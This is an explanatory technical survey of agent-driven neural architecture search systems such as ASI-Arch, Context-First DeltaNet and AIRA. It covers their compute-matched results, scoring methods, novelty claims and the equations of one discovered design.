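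*ASI-Evolve* reports a second comparison with OpenEvolve, on the circle-packing problem. OpenEvolve reached a total radius of 2.6343 after 460 rounds, and ASI-Evolve reached 2.6360 after 17. However, OpenEvolve used older language models, and ASI-Evolve had hints about the answer in its notes. In a more closely matched comparison, with the same language model and similar prompts, ASI-Evolve again did better and its results varied less. This is reasonable evidence for the search method on a problem where each attempt takes little compute and is scored exactly, but testing a neural architecture takes hours of training and the score changes with the seed.

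## Do later systems' designs win at equal training cost and larger scale?

ASI-Arch's finalists read as much text as DeltaNet but needed more computing time, so extra cost may explain part of their lead. A search from October 2026, by a team from UC Santa Barbara, Pennsylvania State University and LinkedIn, largely avoids this problem because every design gets the same amount of training calculation. Its winner, Context-First DeltaNet, had better averages than three human designs in every category at 1.3 billion weights. The margins were small, and Liu and colleagues trained each design only once. (Yujian Liu, who led this work, is not the Yixiu Liu who led the first ASI-Arch paper.)

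### Sixteen agents with different backgrounds

The team consists of 16 agents, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each agent starts with a profile of about 2,000 words on a scientific field, covering its main equations, common mistakes and ways of approaching a problem. The profiles are meant to stop the copies from all proposing the same kind of change. The Bayesian filtering profile, for example, includes advice to judge a prediction error against the expected error, because an error of ten means little if errors of a hundred are normal. Only one of the 16 profiles is specifically about linear attention.

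Each agent keeps a private notebook and its own past conversations. All of them can also read a shared record of proposals, reviews and results.

In each iteration, one agent proposes a change to the memory of Gated DeltaNet-2, the 2026 human design used as the baseline. A technical reviewer checks the mathematics and how much compute it needs, and a second reviewer judges whether the idea is new and worth testing. Neither reviewer knows who wrote the proposal. If the proposal passes, the agent that wrote it revises it and a separate agent writes the code. Afterwards, the proposing agent records what the result supports and what remains unresolved. The main search ran for 80 iterations, 63 of which produced a trained and tested candidate.

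### How the system chooses an agent

Every agent gets one turn in the first 16 iterations. After that, the system picks the agent with the highest value of

average reward + 0.25 × √(log N / n)

where n is the number of iterations the agent has completed and N is the total for the whole team. Older iterations count for less in all of these figures, and their weight halves after every 32 further completions. The first term favours agents whose ideas have worked, and the second favours agents that have had few chances.

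Suppose N is 20, one agent has completed four iterations with an average reward of 0.10, and another has completed one with a reward of 0. Each agent's value is its average reward plus a bonus, which gives 0.10 + 0.22 = 0.32 for the first and 0 + 0.43 = 0.43 for the second, so the second gets the next turn. If it keeps getting no reward, its bonus shrinks and the first agent overtakes it.

An agent gets a reward only if its candidate beats the best design known when the iteration began. If that design scored 0.5, the agent gets 0.2 for a candidate that scores 0.7 and nothing for one that scores 0.4. Failures are never penalized, so agents can try risky ideas.

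### A three-part score

The search ranks candidates by a fitness that Liu and colleagues call utility:

U = ⅓ × [(L_0 − L)/s_L + (Q − Q_0)/s_Q + (R − R_0)/s_R]

L is the loss on unseen text, Q is the average accuracy on eight benchmarks of common-sense reasoning, and R is the accuracy on retrieval, where a model must find a fact planted in a long text. Terms marked 0 are Gated DeltaNet-2's results, so that design scores 0. The three scales s make the measures comparable, based on how much each measure varied in preliminary experiments. Unlike ASI-Arch's fitness score, this score doesn't include ratings from a language-model judge.

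Context-First DeltaNet scored 1.04, while the older human designs Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet scored −0.59 and −1.29. These published scores imply scales of about 0.04 for loss, 0.9 points for reasoning and 9 points for retrieval, which would mean that roughly three-quarters of the winner's score came from retrieval.

The measures used to score candidates affect which design a search finds. In a separate search, Liu and colleagues scored candidates on loss alone. The winner had a much lower perplexity on LAMBADA than Context-First DeltaNet (46.4 against 52.3) but did worse on Wikipedia text, reasoning and retrieval. Most of the reasoning gap came from BoolQ, the yes/no benchmark with erratic scores.

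### Equal calculation instead of equal text

To match compute, Liu and colleagues estimate how many arithmetic operations a design needs for each token of training text:

F = 6P + 3M

P is the number of weights in the layers that transform the token, including the final prediction layer, and M is the amount of arithmetic needed to read and update the memory. P is multiplied by 6 because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction. M is multiplied by 3 because it already counts the arithmetic for a prediction, and training again adds about twice that amount.

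Every design trains until it has used the same total number of operations. At the smaller size, Gated DeltaNet needs about 1.04 billion operations per token, and training it on 15 billion tokens sets the total. Gated DeltaNet-2 needs about 1.15 billion per token, so it trains on only 13.5 billion tokens. Context-First DeltaNet needs almost exactly as many operations per token as its parent, and because of rounding it trains for 6,452 steps instead of the parent's 6,453.

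Equal arithmetic doesn't guarantee equal time, because the count leaves out gates, normalisation and other small operations, which can slow down a graphics processor. A separate rule therefore rejects candidates that take more than 1.2 times as long as the baseline. This comparison is much fairer than ASI-Arch's, but it still lets a candidate use up to a fifth more time than the baseline.

### Results at two sizes

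Context-First DeltaNet supplements its parent's matrix memory with one vector that contributes equally to every query, and it corrects this vector before correcting the matrix. The table compares it with three human designs. Lower is better for the two perplexities, and the other results are percentages of correct answers.

| Design | Tokens (billions) | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, LAMBADA | Reasoning | Synthetic retrieval | Retrieval from real documents |
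|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **150 million weights** | | | | | | |
| Gated DeltaNet | 15.00 | 35.15 | 64.03 | 42.88 | 16.94 | – |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 14.82 | 34.63 | 56.64 | 41.94 | 22.03 | – |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 13.53 | 34.93 | 54.74 | 43.60 | 25.79 | – |
| Context-First DeltaNet | 13.53 | 33.84 | 52.33 | 43.29 | 29.76 | – |
| **1.3 billion weights** | | | | | | |
| Gated DeltaNet | 100.00 | 16.27 | 12.04 | 53.73 | 54.99 | 33.17 |
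| Kimi Delta Attention | 99.24 | 16.05 | 11.66 | 53.90 | 59.11 | 32.47 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 87.18 | 16.05 | 11.22 | 52.65 | 66.86 | 32.52 |
| Context-First DeltaNet | 87.17 | 15.74 | 11.04 | 54.53 | 67.29 | 33.41 |

At the smaller size, the new design beat its parent on everything except reasoning, where it was 0.31 points behind. At the larger size, it scored highest on every measure, beating its parent by 1.88 points in reasoning, 0.43 in synthetic retrieval and 0.89 in retrieval from real documents.

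The parent, Gated DeltaNet-2, is a weak baseline in two of these categories, reasoning and retrieval from real documents. With compute matched, it did worse in both than the older Gated DeltaNet, probably in part because it was trained on 13% less text. The new design's lead shrinks to 0.63 points in reasoning and 0.24 points in retrieval from real documents when it is compared with the best human design in each category.

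BoolQ again inflates the reasoning figure. At the larger size, Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 56.3% on it and Context-First DeltaNet scored 62.8%, barely above the score a program would get by always answering "yes". Without BoolQ, the lead over the parent is 1.22 points and the lead over Kimi Delta Attention is 0.33.

Perplexity is again the steadier measure, and it shows a real but modest improvement. On Wikipedia text at the larger model size, the new design's perplexity is 1.9% lower than its parent's. The human-designed change from Gated DeltaNet to Gated DeltaNet-2 lowered perplexity by 1.4% in the same test. On LAMBADA, the human-designed change lowered it by 6.8%, compared with 1.6% for the new design.

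The advantage was smaller at the larger size. At 150 million weights, Context-First DeltaNet's perplexity was 3.1% lower than its parent's on Wikipedia text and 4.4% lower on LAMBADA. With only one run at each of two sizes, these results can't establish whether the advantage would keep shrinking in much larger models.

### A retrieval score that misled the search

The search used a simplified retrieval test. The evaluator gave the model the first token of the answer, then supplied the correct preceding tokens before each later prediction. The model passed if its top prediction was right for every remaining token. In the full test, it had to generate the whole answer itself.

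On the easiest task, finding a number hidden in repetitive filler, the two methods ranked the small models in opposite order. In a text of about 4,000 tokens, Context-First DeltaNet scored 98.4% with the shortcut and 1.0% in the full test, while its parent scored 25.0% and 19.2%. The new design could apparently complete a number when given the beginning but could seldom produce the beginning itself.

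This one task accounts for about 60% of the new design's retrieval gain during the search, and so for roughly 0.47 of its utility of 1.04. The full test still confirmed an advantage on other tasks. When the fact was a number hidden in essays of about 2,000 tokens, Context-First DeltaNet found it 81.0% of the time, compared with 45.6% for its parent.

At 1.3 billion weights, the new design's weakness on filler almost disappeared, and it scored 99.6% at about 4,000 tokens. Its strength on essays also disappeared. At the same length, it found 74.2% of the numbers hidden in essays, while its parent found 89.2%. It was much better than its parent at recalling long random identifiers (50.4% against 18.8%) but mostly worse when the text contained several similar facts.

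Across the 14 combinations of task and length, the new design won six, lost six and tied two. Its average lead of 0.43 points combines large gains and large losses, and is small enough that a different set of test questions might reverse it. Nearly all of its lead over its parent on real documents comes from FDA, the benchmark built on US Food and Drug Administration documents.

### Did the team's organisation help?

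Liu and colleagues repeated the search without parts of the organisation. One version had no scientific profiles, another wiped each agent's private memory between iterations, and a third made the agents take turns in a fixed order. The last column counts candidates that scored higher than the earlier candidate they were based on.

| Version | Runs | Best utility | Candidates tested | Improved on their parent |
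|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 1 | 1.04 | 63 | 9 of 41 |
| Without profiles | 1 | 0.54 | 67 | 12 of 42 |
| Without private memory | 1 | 0.56 | 65 | 5 of 32 |
| Fixed order of turns | 1 | 0.76 | 68 | 15 of 46 |

The full team found the best design, but each result is the highest score from one search. The full team's best candidate appeared only at iteration 68, so bad luck late in the search could have changed the ranking. Two of the reduced versions also reused the full team's first 16 iterations, which makes their comparison with the full team more controlled, but the searches weren't independent.

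About 22% of the full team's candidates improved on their parents, compared with 29% without profiles and 33% with turns in a fixed order. The full team's lower rate may be partly because better parents are harder to beat. Without the task that misled the search, the winner's utility would have been about 0.57. That is close to the best results of the two weakest versions, although their scores may include similar gains.

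Liu and colleagues argue that the profiles helped the team escape a dead end, since the version without them made no progress after iteration 22. They may be right, but a second run without profiles might have found its best design later. The agents also borrowed from one another about as often without profiles. In both versions, when a proposal built on an earlier candidate, that candidate came from another agent roughly three-quarters of the time.

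### AIRA-Compose rearranges known blocks

Meta's AIRA project tests designs of about the same size in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, May 2026). One system, AIRA-Compose, searches for good arrangements of existing building blocks, and another, AIRA-Design, has agents write new mechanisms.

An arrangement specifies which kind of block goes in each position. Some of AIRA-Compose's models use only transformer components, and others mix them with Mamba layers. Three kinds of block in 16 positions, for example, allow 3^16, or about 43 million, arrangements. Searching through arrangements is close to classical neural architecture search, except that language models choose which ones to try.

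Eleven agents had 24 hours to explore arrangements, using models with only millions of weights. Pepe and colleagues then enlarged the best designs to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights. The result was 14 architectures in two families, AIRAformers and AIRAhybrids.

In the main comparison, at 1 billion weights, the new architectures consistently did better than both Llama 3.2, a transformer that Meta released in 2024, and designs from Composer, an earlier search system. AIRAformer-D improved accuracy over Llama 3.2 by 2.4%, and AIRAhybrid-D by 3.8%.

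These models were trained on a fixed number of tokens, according to a summary on Scripps AI Enablement's project page, *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)*. They are therefore compared with Llama 3.2's architecture trained on the same number of tokens, not with the released Llama 3.2, which had far more training. The amount of computation could still differ between designs, as it did for ASI-Arch, because different blocks need different amounts of arithmetic per token.

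Pepe and colleagues also compare how quickly the designs improve with more compute. AIRAformer-C scales 54% faster than Llama 3.2 and 71% faster than Composer's best transformer. AIRAhybrid-C scales 23% faster than Nemotron-2, a hybrid design from Nvidia, and 37% faster than Composer's best hybrid.

Researchers often describe such an improvement with a power law, in which loss is proportional to C^(−b) for an amount of compute C. If one design has b = 0.05 and a rival has b = 0.077, which is 54% larger, ten times the compute lowers the first design's loss by 11% and the rival's by 16%. If the curves kept their shape, the rival's advantage would become very large over a wide enough range of compute.

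A steeper curve doesn't necessarily mean a lower loss, since it may start higher. Small errors in its slope also become large errors in predicted loss when researchers extend it far beyond the models they trained. The designs with the headline gains in accuracy (the two marked D) are not the ones with the headline gains in scaling (the two marked C), so a developer would have to choose between them or test both. The scaling results are more direct evidence about performance at equal training cost than the comparison at a fixed number of tokens, but they can't replace training a large model.

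### AIRA-Design writes new mechanisms

AIRA-Design gives its 20 agents more freedom and a harder job. One task was to write new attention mechanisms for Long Range Arena, a benchmark of how well models handle long inputs. The agents' best designs came within 2.3% of the human state of the art on document matching and within 2.6% on text classification, but did not beat it on either.

AIRA-Design's agents did better at improving an entire training program. The Autoresearch benchmark, which builds on a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, fixes the training time and measures the result in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of unseen text. Lower is better. An agent that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and a greedy search reached 0.968, beating the best published result.

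A fixed time limit is a strict way to hold training resources equal, because a slow design gets through less text before the time runs out. But the agents could change everything in the program, including the learning rate and data processing. The record is therefore good evidence that they can make training more efficient, but weaker evidence that they can invent better architectures.

### A language model and a conventional search

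AgentNAS, from July 2026, uses a language model to design the search space and a conventional evolutionary algorithm to do most of the searching. Jeong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to propose up to 160 complete networks. The system takes the best one as a seed and divides it into up to 20 slots, each with up to eight interchangeable modules. The evolutionary search then tests up to 160 combinations.

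The slots keep the problem manageable. Twenty slots with eight options each allow about 10^18 combinations, which is large but typical of classical search spaces. When Jeong and colleagues gave every operation its own slot in an early experiment, the number rose to about 10^90.

AgentNAS produced the best result on 11 of 17 tasks, which range from classifying satellite images to predicting fluid flow. Ten of the tasks come with an expert-designed network, and AgentNAS beat it on all ten. The language model's seed alone beat the best published result on 10 of the 17 tasks.

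On the other seven tasks, Jeong and colleagues didn't tell the language model what the data represented. It could still inspect the data, but it recognised the subject of only one task, a chess problem, so it is less likely to have been recalling known solutions. AgentNAS's average error on these tasks was 13.06%. Choosing the best of six conventional methods separately for each task gives 15.04%. Including the best results from einspace, a more flexible search method, lowers that to about 13.6%, which is still slightly worse than AgentNAS alone.

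These results are weak evidence of how the designs compare at equal training compute. Jeong and colleagues limited each test in the search to one hour on one graphics processor, but the networks could differ in size and training settings. They took nearly all the rival results from earlier papers and ran AgentNAS once per task for the main comparison. AgentNAS evaluated fewer networks than einspace, though, at most 320 compared with 500 or more.

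### Searching by family

EvoTreeNAD uses a language model throughout but changes how the search selects designs to build on. Yu and colleagues arrange all designs in a family tree, with each new network as the child of the one it modifies. The system rates a network by the best results among that network and its descendants, not just its own score.

Suppose one family has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and another has 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The second has the higher overall average, 0.65 against 0.55, but if the rule counts only the top half of each family, the first has the higher average, 0.85 against 0.70. The search therefore continues with a family that has produced several excellent designs, even if it has also produced bad ones. A single lucky success counts for less as the family grows, because the top half includes more designs.

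At each step, the search starts from the root of the tree and follows the most valuable branch until it reaches a network with room for another child. If a branch's later descendants perform worse than expected, the search can return to a branch it left earlier. In a controlled study on CIFAR-10, this method did better than generating designs directly, always continuing from the best new design, or ranking families by their full average.

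Besides its 2.05% error on CIFAR-10, EvoTreeNAD reached 15.09% error on CIFAR-100 and beat the strongest listed rival on six medical imaging tasks. As with AgentNAS, its networks did not have to use the same amount of training compute as their rivals. EvoTreeNAD's score includes a bonus for small networks, but this does not make the comparison equal. HypoExplore, the system behind *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition*, targeted lightweight networks and reached 5.89% error on CIFAR-10.

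### Use in released models

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Pepe and colleagues report that a released language model uses one of their architectures. Companies don't always publish their designs, so this is weak evidence that none does. Scripps AI Enablement lists AIRA's code as unreleased, which would make it harder for outside developers to try those designs.

A developer's decision to use such a design would provide evidence that another benchmark table wouldn't, because training a large model is expensive and the developer would have to weigh a gain of perhaps 2% in perplexity against the work of optimising new code and the risk that the gain disappears at a larger size. Context-First DeltaNet has passed a fair test at 1.3 billion weights, but nobody has published a comparison at the size of a leading commercial model.

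## How new are the discovered designs?

The most visible new part of Context-First DeltaNet is a vector that the network stores next to its memory matrix. The idea behind it comes from a paper that human researchers had published five months earlier, and Yujian Liu and colleagues cite that paper. The order in which the network corrects the vector and the matrix seems to be the agents' own idea. Whether the whole design counts as new depends on what "new" means, and people in this field use the word for three different things:

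- New to the search: the system hasn't tried the design before in the same run.
- New to the literature: nobody has published it.
- New in principle: it works in a way that earlier designs didn't.

If a system widens DeltaNet's short filters from four tokens to seven, the result may be new to the search and may well be new to the literature, since few people would publish such a small change, but it isn't new in principle. The delta rule comes closer to being new in principle because it changed how linear attention writes to its memory, though the rule itself had existed for other purposes since 1960.

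### What the novelty checks can detect

Two other systems from 2026 measure novelty explicitly. Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, repeatedly retrain a language model on the best image networks it has designed. Loo and Braga-Neto (2026), in *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery*, run 16 simulated laboratories that design neural operators, networks that learn to solve the equations of physics.

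| System | What it compares each candidate with | Novelty it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch | The rationales of its own earlier candidates | New to the search |
| Genesys | Its own earlier proposals | New to the search |
| Loo and Braga-Neto's laboratories | The other designs in the current population | New to the search |
| Khalid and colleagues' loop | The code of its training examples and of earlier candidates in the same round | New to the search and to one collection of existing code |
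| The team behind Context-First DeltaNet | Earlier research and the team's own results | New to the search and to the literature |

Only the last of these checks covers the research literature in general, and it relies on a language model to recognise earlier work. Yujian Liu and colleagues warn that their agents may miss earlier research and that their safeguards don't guarantee novelty.

The check that Khalid and colleagues use is the most exact, and also the easiest to pass. It cuts each program into short, overlapping runs of tokens and computes how much two programs A and B have in common:

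J(A, B) = number of runs that A and B share / number of different runs in A and B together

The system rejects a candidate if J is above about 0.9. If two programs have 100 runs each and share 90 of them, they have 110 distinct runs between them, so J is 90/110, or 0.82, and the second program would pass as new. This test works well for keeping near-copies out of the training data, but a programmer could rewrite a well-known network in an unusual style and pass it.

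None of the systems can check whether a design is new in principle. Someone would first have to understand how the design works.

### Where ASI-Arch's components came from

Yixiu Liu and colleagues, who built ASI-Arch, tried to trace the components of its designs to their sources. In the best designs, 48.6% of the components came from the system's notes on human papers and 44.8% from its analyses of earlier experiments. The remaining 6.6% came from neither, compared with 10.1% across all the designs in the search.

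A language model classified the components, so these percentages are less exact than they look. Mistakes matter most for the smallest category, original components. If the model wrongly labelled 5% of the borrowed components as original and overlooked 5% of the original ones, the true share of original components in the best designs would be just under 2%. If it labelled no borrowed components as original but overlooked half of the original ones, the true share would be about 13%.

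The categories also don't match any of the three meanings of "new". The notes cover only about 100 papers, most of them on linear attention, so a component from a 2015 paper on image recognition could count as original, even though the language model that proposed it was probably trained on text describing it. The share from earlier experiments must contain human ideas as well. If one candidate uses a gate from a published paper and scores well, and a later candidate includes the same gate because of that score, the gate may count as a lesson from experience the second time. The 48.6% is therefore probably an underestimate of how much of the best designs came from people.

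Original components were about a third less common in the best designs than in the search as a whole. This may be because unfamiliar ideas usually failed, or because many of the best designs came late in the search. Later candidates had more experimental results to draw on, so a larger share of their components would come from those results regardless of how well original components worked.

In a further experiment, GPT-5.5 rather than people compiled the reading list. The search reached a best total of 2.5500 out of 3, compared with 2.5161 for a run with the human list. Two runs with the human list had differed by more than this, so the lists seem about equally useful. People may not need to select the papers, but this experiment doesn't show how well the system would do without any papers.

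### How many ideas do the 105 designs contain?

The best ASI-Arch designs concentrate on gates and convolutions, two of the field's most familiar components. The names also repeat words, with 22 of the 100 in the revised list beginning with "Adaptive" and 15 with "FusionGate". Nine of the 105 designs share four names, and Yixiu Liu and colleagues note that designs with the same name are similar.

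Similar designs can get different scores. The list contains three designs called AdaptiveFusionNet, and their losses at 340 million weights differ by up to 0.0275, nearly as much as the 0.0287 between DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. A difference of this size is therefore not evidence that two designs rest on different ideas.

Names are only a rough guide, and descriptions are more useful, because two of the five finalists, HierGateNet and AdaMultiPathGateNet, don't appear in the list under those names. The first version of the paper showcases two designs, StreamAwareRouter and HybridGateFlow. Both compute a weight for each of several paths (the delta rule, convolutions and a direct copy) and add up the weighted outputs. They differ mainly in which convolutions they use and how they summarise the signals before computing the weights.

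A few ideas are enough to produce a long list of designs like these. The finalists divide weight among their paths in three ways: with one router, with two routers in sequence, or with independent gates. A designer could add any of six options:

- a long convolution
- a guaranteed minimum share for every path
- a penalty for relying on a single path
- an adjustable preference for one path over the others
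- summary statistics as an input to the router
- a separate decay rate for each head (a layer usually has several heads, which are smaller memories working side by side)

These choices allow 3 × 2^6, or 192, combinations, more than the 105 designs on the list. Based on their names and published descriptions, the 105 designs probably contain between ten and twenty distinct ideas. This is a rough estimate, and a reliable count would require reading all the programs.

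### Human precedents for the finalists

Nearly every part of the five finalist architectures has a well-known human precedent. The short convolutions were already in DeltaNet. Most of the routing methods come from work on mixtures of experts, in which a router sets how much each of several subnetworks contributes to the output.

| Part | Finalist | Earlier human use |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel paths | All five | Inception, an image network from 2014 |
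| A gate between copying the input and transforming it | PathGateFusionNet | Highway networks, 2015 |
| A router that divides weight among paths | ContentSharpRouter | Mixtures of experts, 1991 |
| Routing in two stages | PathGateFusionNet, HierGateNet | Hierarchical mixtures of experts, 1994 |
| A penalty for relying on one path | AdaMultiPathGateNet | Large mixture-of-experts language models, 2017 |
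| Learned sharpness of the weights | ContentSharpRouter | CLIP, a model of images and text from 2021 |
| A decay rate for each head | FusionGatedFIRNet | RetNet, 2023 |

The discovered designs do not always match earlier human ones exactly. RetNet fixes each head's decay rate in advance, while FusionGatedFIRNet learns it in training. Gated DeltaNet, a human design from 2024, already had a decay rate that changes with every token, so FusionGatedFIRNet's decay is a simpler version of an existing idea.

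HierGateNet's adjustable minimum share for each path is the part with the least obvious precedent. Fixed minimums are a common safeguard in machine learning, but a learned minimum that changes with the input may be new to the literature.

If the search had found a new principle, it should also help designs outside the DeltaNet family. The revised ASI-Arch paper reports results for variants of three such designs at 340 million weights: Mamba2, HGRN2 and GLA. HGRN2 and GLA, like Mamba2, are human designs whose compute grows linearly with input length. Average accuracy rose by 0.35 points for Mamba2, 0.14 for HGRN2 and 2.05 for GLA. Unmodified GLA scored more than two points below the other two, and its variant only roughly matched their unmodified versions. The change may have given GLA something that the others already had. A new principle would more likely have helped all three, although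 one result per design is too little evidence to rule it out.

### The missing intercept in linear attention

The vector in Context-First DeltaNet has a clear source. In *Parallax* (2026), Zuo, Pai and colleagues treat attention as a regression problem: the memory has to predict a value v from a key k. The general linear prediction is

v = W k + b

where W is a matrix and b is a vector called the intercept. Zuo and colleagues point out that standard linear attention leaves out b.

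A small example shows the effect of leaving out the intercept. Suppose a memory with one-number keys has to store the value 11 under key 1 and the value 12 under key 2. With an intercept, v = k + 10 gives both values exactly. Without one, the prediction has to be a multiple of the key, so no separate term can hold the part that the two values have in common, roughly 10. The least-squares fit is then v = 7k, which gives 7 and 14.

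*Parallax* is mainly about a design that keeps the softmax, but its analysis also covers linear attention with an intercept, as the limiting case where all earlier tokens get equal weight. The intercept is then based on the average of the values so far. Context-First DeltaNet also has a vector that serves as an intercept, but updates it by correcting prediction errors, as the delta rule does for the matrix.

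Four agents contributed to the final version. The specialist in linear attention added the vector, and a second agent let the network learn the reference point from which it measures keys. A third, with a background in adaptive filtering, adjusted the size of the corrections to compensate for the new reference point. The next revision corrected the matrix before the vector, which improved text prediction but weakened reasoning and retrieval. A fourth agent, whose profile covered predictive representations, reversed the order, and the result was Context-First DeltaNet.

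This is more convincing evidence of invention than ASI-Arch's percentages, because a reader can see which part came from a paper and which parts the agents added. The agents also had to interpret a test result to make the final choice. But the design extends a published idea, and regression has been done with an intercept since the method was first developed.

### Do language models stick to familiar patterns?

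*LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* assumes that they do. In its system, an ordinary algorithm decides what kind of change to make and which parts it involves, and the language model fills in the details. Some prompts encourage the model to follow its prior knowledge, some push it to go against that knowledge, and others leave it little to decide. The system learns from results which kind of prompt to use more often.

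In the paper's ablations, relying less on the language model could lead to better architectures. This is only indirect evidence for the assumption, because part of the improvement could come from the algorithm making reliable edits where free-form code often fails. The method is also still shaped by human habits, since it takes its building blocks from existing source code.

Loo and Braga-Neto compare a language model with simple rules more directly. Their laboratories combine blocks from five families, including Fourier, wavelet and attention blocks. In one version, a language model planned the designs and reviewed those of other laboratories. In the other, simple rules did both jobs with the same training budget. Each version ran three times on each of five problems.

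Of the 15 winning designs from the rule-based laboratories, three used a single family of blocks throughout, and most of the others relied heavily on one. Every winner from the language model mixed at least four of the five families, but only one rule-based winner did. Loo and Braga-Neto conclude that the language model preserves diversity.

Their records also suggest that the designs may be less new than they seem. In 4,817 planning decisions, the language model chose to make a hybrid 99.8% of the time. Nearly all the designs mixed many kinds of block, so they resembled one another. On one problem, the winning designs from two of the three runs had the same four blocks in the same order. Part of this preference for hybrids came from the prompt, which told the model to try something different when the laboratories converged. The hybrids were no more accurate than the rule-based designs, though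 on one problem they needed less than half as many weights on average.

ASI-Arch's designs similarly run several known mechanisms side by side and combine them with a router. The two systems used different language models and prompts, so it is plausible that language models generally tend to combine known mechanisms. But ASI-Arch's selection process could also have produced this pattern, because new candidates descend from earlier winners.

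Training can change what a language model proposes. Khalid and colleagues began with 849 networks collected by people and ran 22 rounds of generation and retraining, which added 455 networks that passed their check for near-copies. Among networks that trained successfully, the share reaching 40% accuracy after one pass through the images rose from 2% in the first round to 97% by round 18.

This is good evidence that the model's proposals shifted towards networks that learn quickly, but weaker evidence that their range widened. The prompt allowed only standard operations, and the new networks varied in familiar ways, such as depth and the use of shortcuts between layers. The range may also have narrowed late in the run. The share of working programs fell from a peak of 74.5% to 41.8% in the last round, which Khalid and colleagues attribute to overspecialisation.

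Giving agents different scientific backgrounds is another way to widen the range of designs. In the Context-First DeltaNet work, agents with varied backgrounds found a better design than agents without them, though each setup was run only once. The contribution from the agent with a background in adaptive filtering at least fits that background.

### Borrowing under new names

Language models may also reuse published ideas without anyone noticing. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 research documents written by language models. Earlier studies had instead asked experts to rate how novel language models' ideas seemed.

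The experts found that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased the method of an existing paper step by step or borrowed significantly from one. None of the 12 credited the source, and plagiarism detectors missed the borrowing. Because the sample is only 50 documents, the true rate could plausibly be between 14% and 37%. The experts may also have missed borrowing from papers they didn't know or find.

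*Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) says that existing ideas are typically disguised by changed terminology and a different order of presentation. ASI-Arch's novelty check compares written rationales, so it would be vulnerable to both even if it covered published papers. For example, a rationale for "hierarchical path-aware gating" doesn't look much like a paper on mixtures of experts, even though the mechanisms are closely related.

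The 24% figure doesn't apply directly to neural architectures, because the study examined research documents rather than tested designs, and the documents came from older models than those used in the latest searches. The study does show that asking whether an idea seems new is a poor test of novelty. A better test for the 105 ASI-Arch designs would be to give specialists the code and ask them to find the closest published mechanism for each part.

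### "Move 37" and ordinary research

The first ASI-Arch paper compares its designs to move 37, a famous move AlphaGo made in its second game of Go against Lee Sedol. The move surprised professional commentators, some of whom took it for a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose it about once in 10,000 times. It turned out to be a strong move, and professional players later studied it.

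The ASI-Arch designs don't meet that standard. Yixiu Liu and colleagues illustrate the comparison with StreamAwareRouter and HybridGateFlow, but they also liken HybridGateFlow's structure to a mixture of experts, a kind of design specialists would easily recognize. Nobody has estimated how often human researchers would propose something similar, so the claim that people would have overlooked it has no support. The improvements are also modest and require extra computation.

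Human research in this field also mostly recombines known parts, though, so it would be unfair to dismiss the discovered designs just for doing so. The transformer combined attention, shortcuts between layers and a method of normalisation, all in use before 2017, and was original largely because it left out the recurrent network that people had considered necessary. Yujian Liu and colleagues describe the main human designs for linear attention as changes to one or two choices each. For example, RetNet added a fixed decay, and GLA and Mamba2 made the decay depend on the input. Gated DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet-2 were changes of a similar size.

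Context-First DeltaNet fits into that series. It extends one recent idea and gives a small improvement with the same amount of training compute. Other researchers would call it a contribution if a doctoral student had produced it, and there is no good reason to hold agents to a stricter standard.

The case for the ASI-Arch finalists is weaker because each adds several known parts to DeltaNet at once. A useful new combination can be a discovery, but the evidence has to show that the gain comes from the combination rather than from one familiar part. Yang and colleagues provided such evidence for Gated DeltaNet by comparing it with two designs that each have only one of its two mechanisms.

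## Can a person read a discovered design and say what it computes?

A competent reader can say what the five ASI-Arch finalists compute, though it takes more words than for Context-First DeltaNet. FusionGatedFIRNet, which had the highest average at 1.3 billion weights, can be written in a few lines of algebra. The first version of Xu and colleagues' ASI-Arch paper describes the design in words, without equations, so the equations below are a reconstruction that uses DeltaNet's standard parts to fill gaps in the description.

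### FusionGatedFIRNet as equations

Each head of the layer does the same calculation with its own learned weights. For token t, the head turns the token's representation x_t into a query q_t, a key k_t, a value v_t and a write strength β_t, as DeltaNet does. Four paths then carry information towards the output.

The delta-rule path keeps a memory matrix S_t and reads it with the query:

S_t = ρ S_(t-1) + β_t (v_t − ρ S_(t-1) k_t) k_t^T

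r_t = S_t q_t

Here r_t is what the memory returns. Without ρ, this is DeltaNet's update. Frankenstein Transformer's *Source code for src.model.attention.gated.deltanet_attn*, a published implementation of DeltaNet, contains the same equation with its terms in a different order. Each head learns one retention value, ρ, between 0 and 1, and multiplies its memory by ρ at every token. An entry that nothing overwrites loses half its strength in about 69 tokens when ρ is 0.99 and in about 690 when ρ is 0.999, so different heads can remember over different distances.

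The two convolution paths bypass the memory and filter the most recent values:

s_t = sum over i from 0 to n − 1 of a_i v_(t-i)

l_t = sum over i from 0 to N − 1 of b_i v_(t-i)

The short filter covers the last n tokens and the long filter the last N. Their weights, a_i and b_i, are learned in training and then stay fixed. Both are finite impulse response filters, hence the "FIR" in the name. The direct path passes on v_t unchanged.

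A small network then computes a score z from x_t for each path, and the sigmoid function σ turns each score into a gate g = σ(z) between 0 and 1. The head adds up the gated paths:

o_t = g_r r_t + g_s s_t + g_l l_t + g_v v_t

The gates change with every token. The layer finally joins the outputs o_t of all its heads and mixes them with a learned matrix.

A reader can shorten this further. The short filter, the long filter and the direct copy are all weighted sums of recent values, so they merge into a single filter:

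o_t = g_r r_t + sum over i from 0 to N − 1 of c_i v_(t-i)

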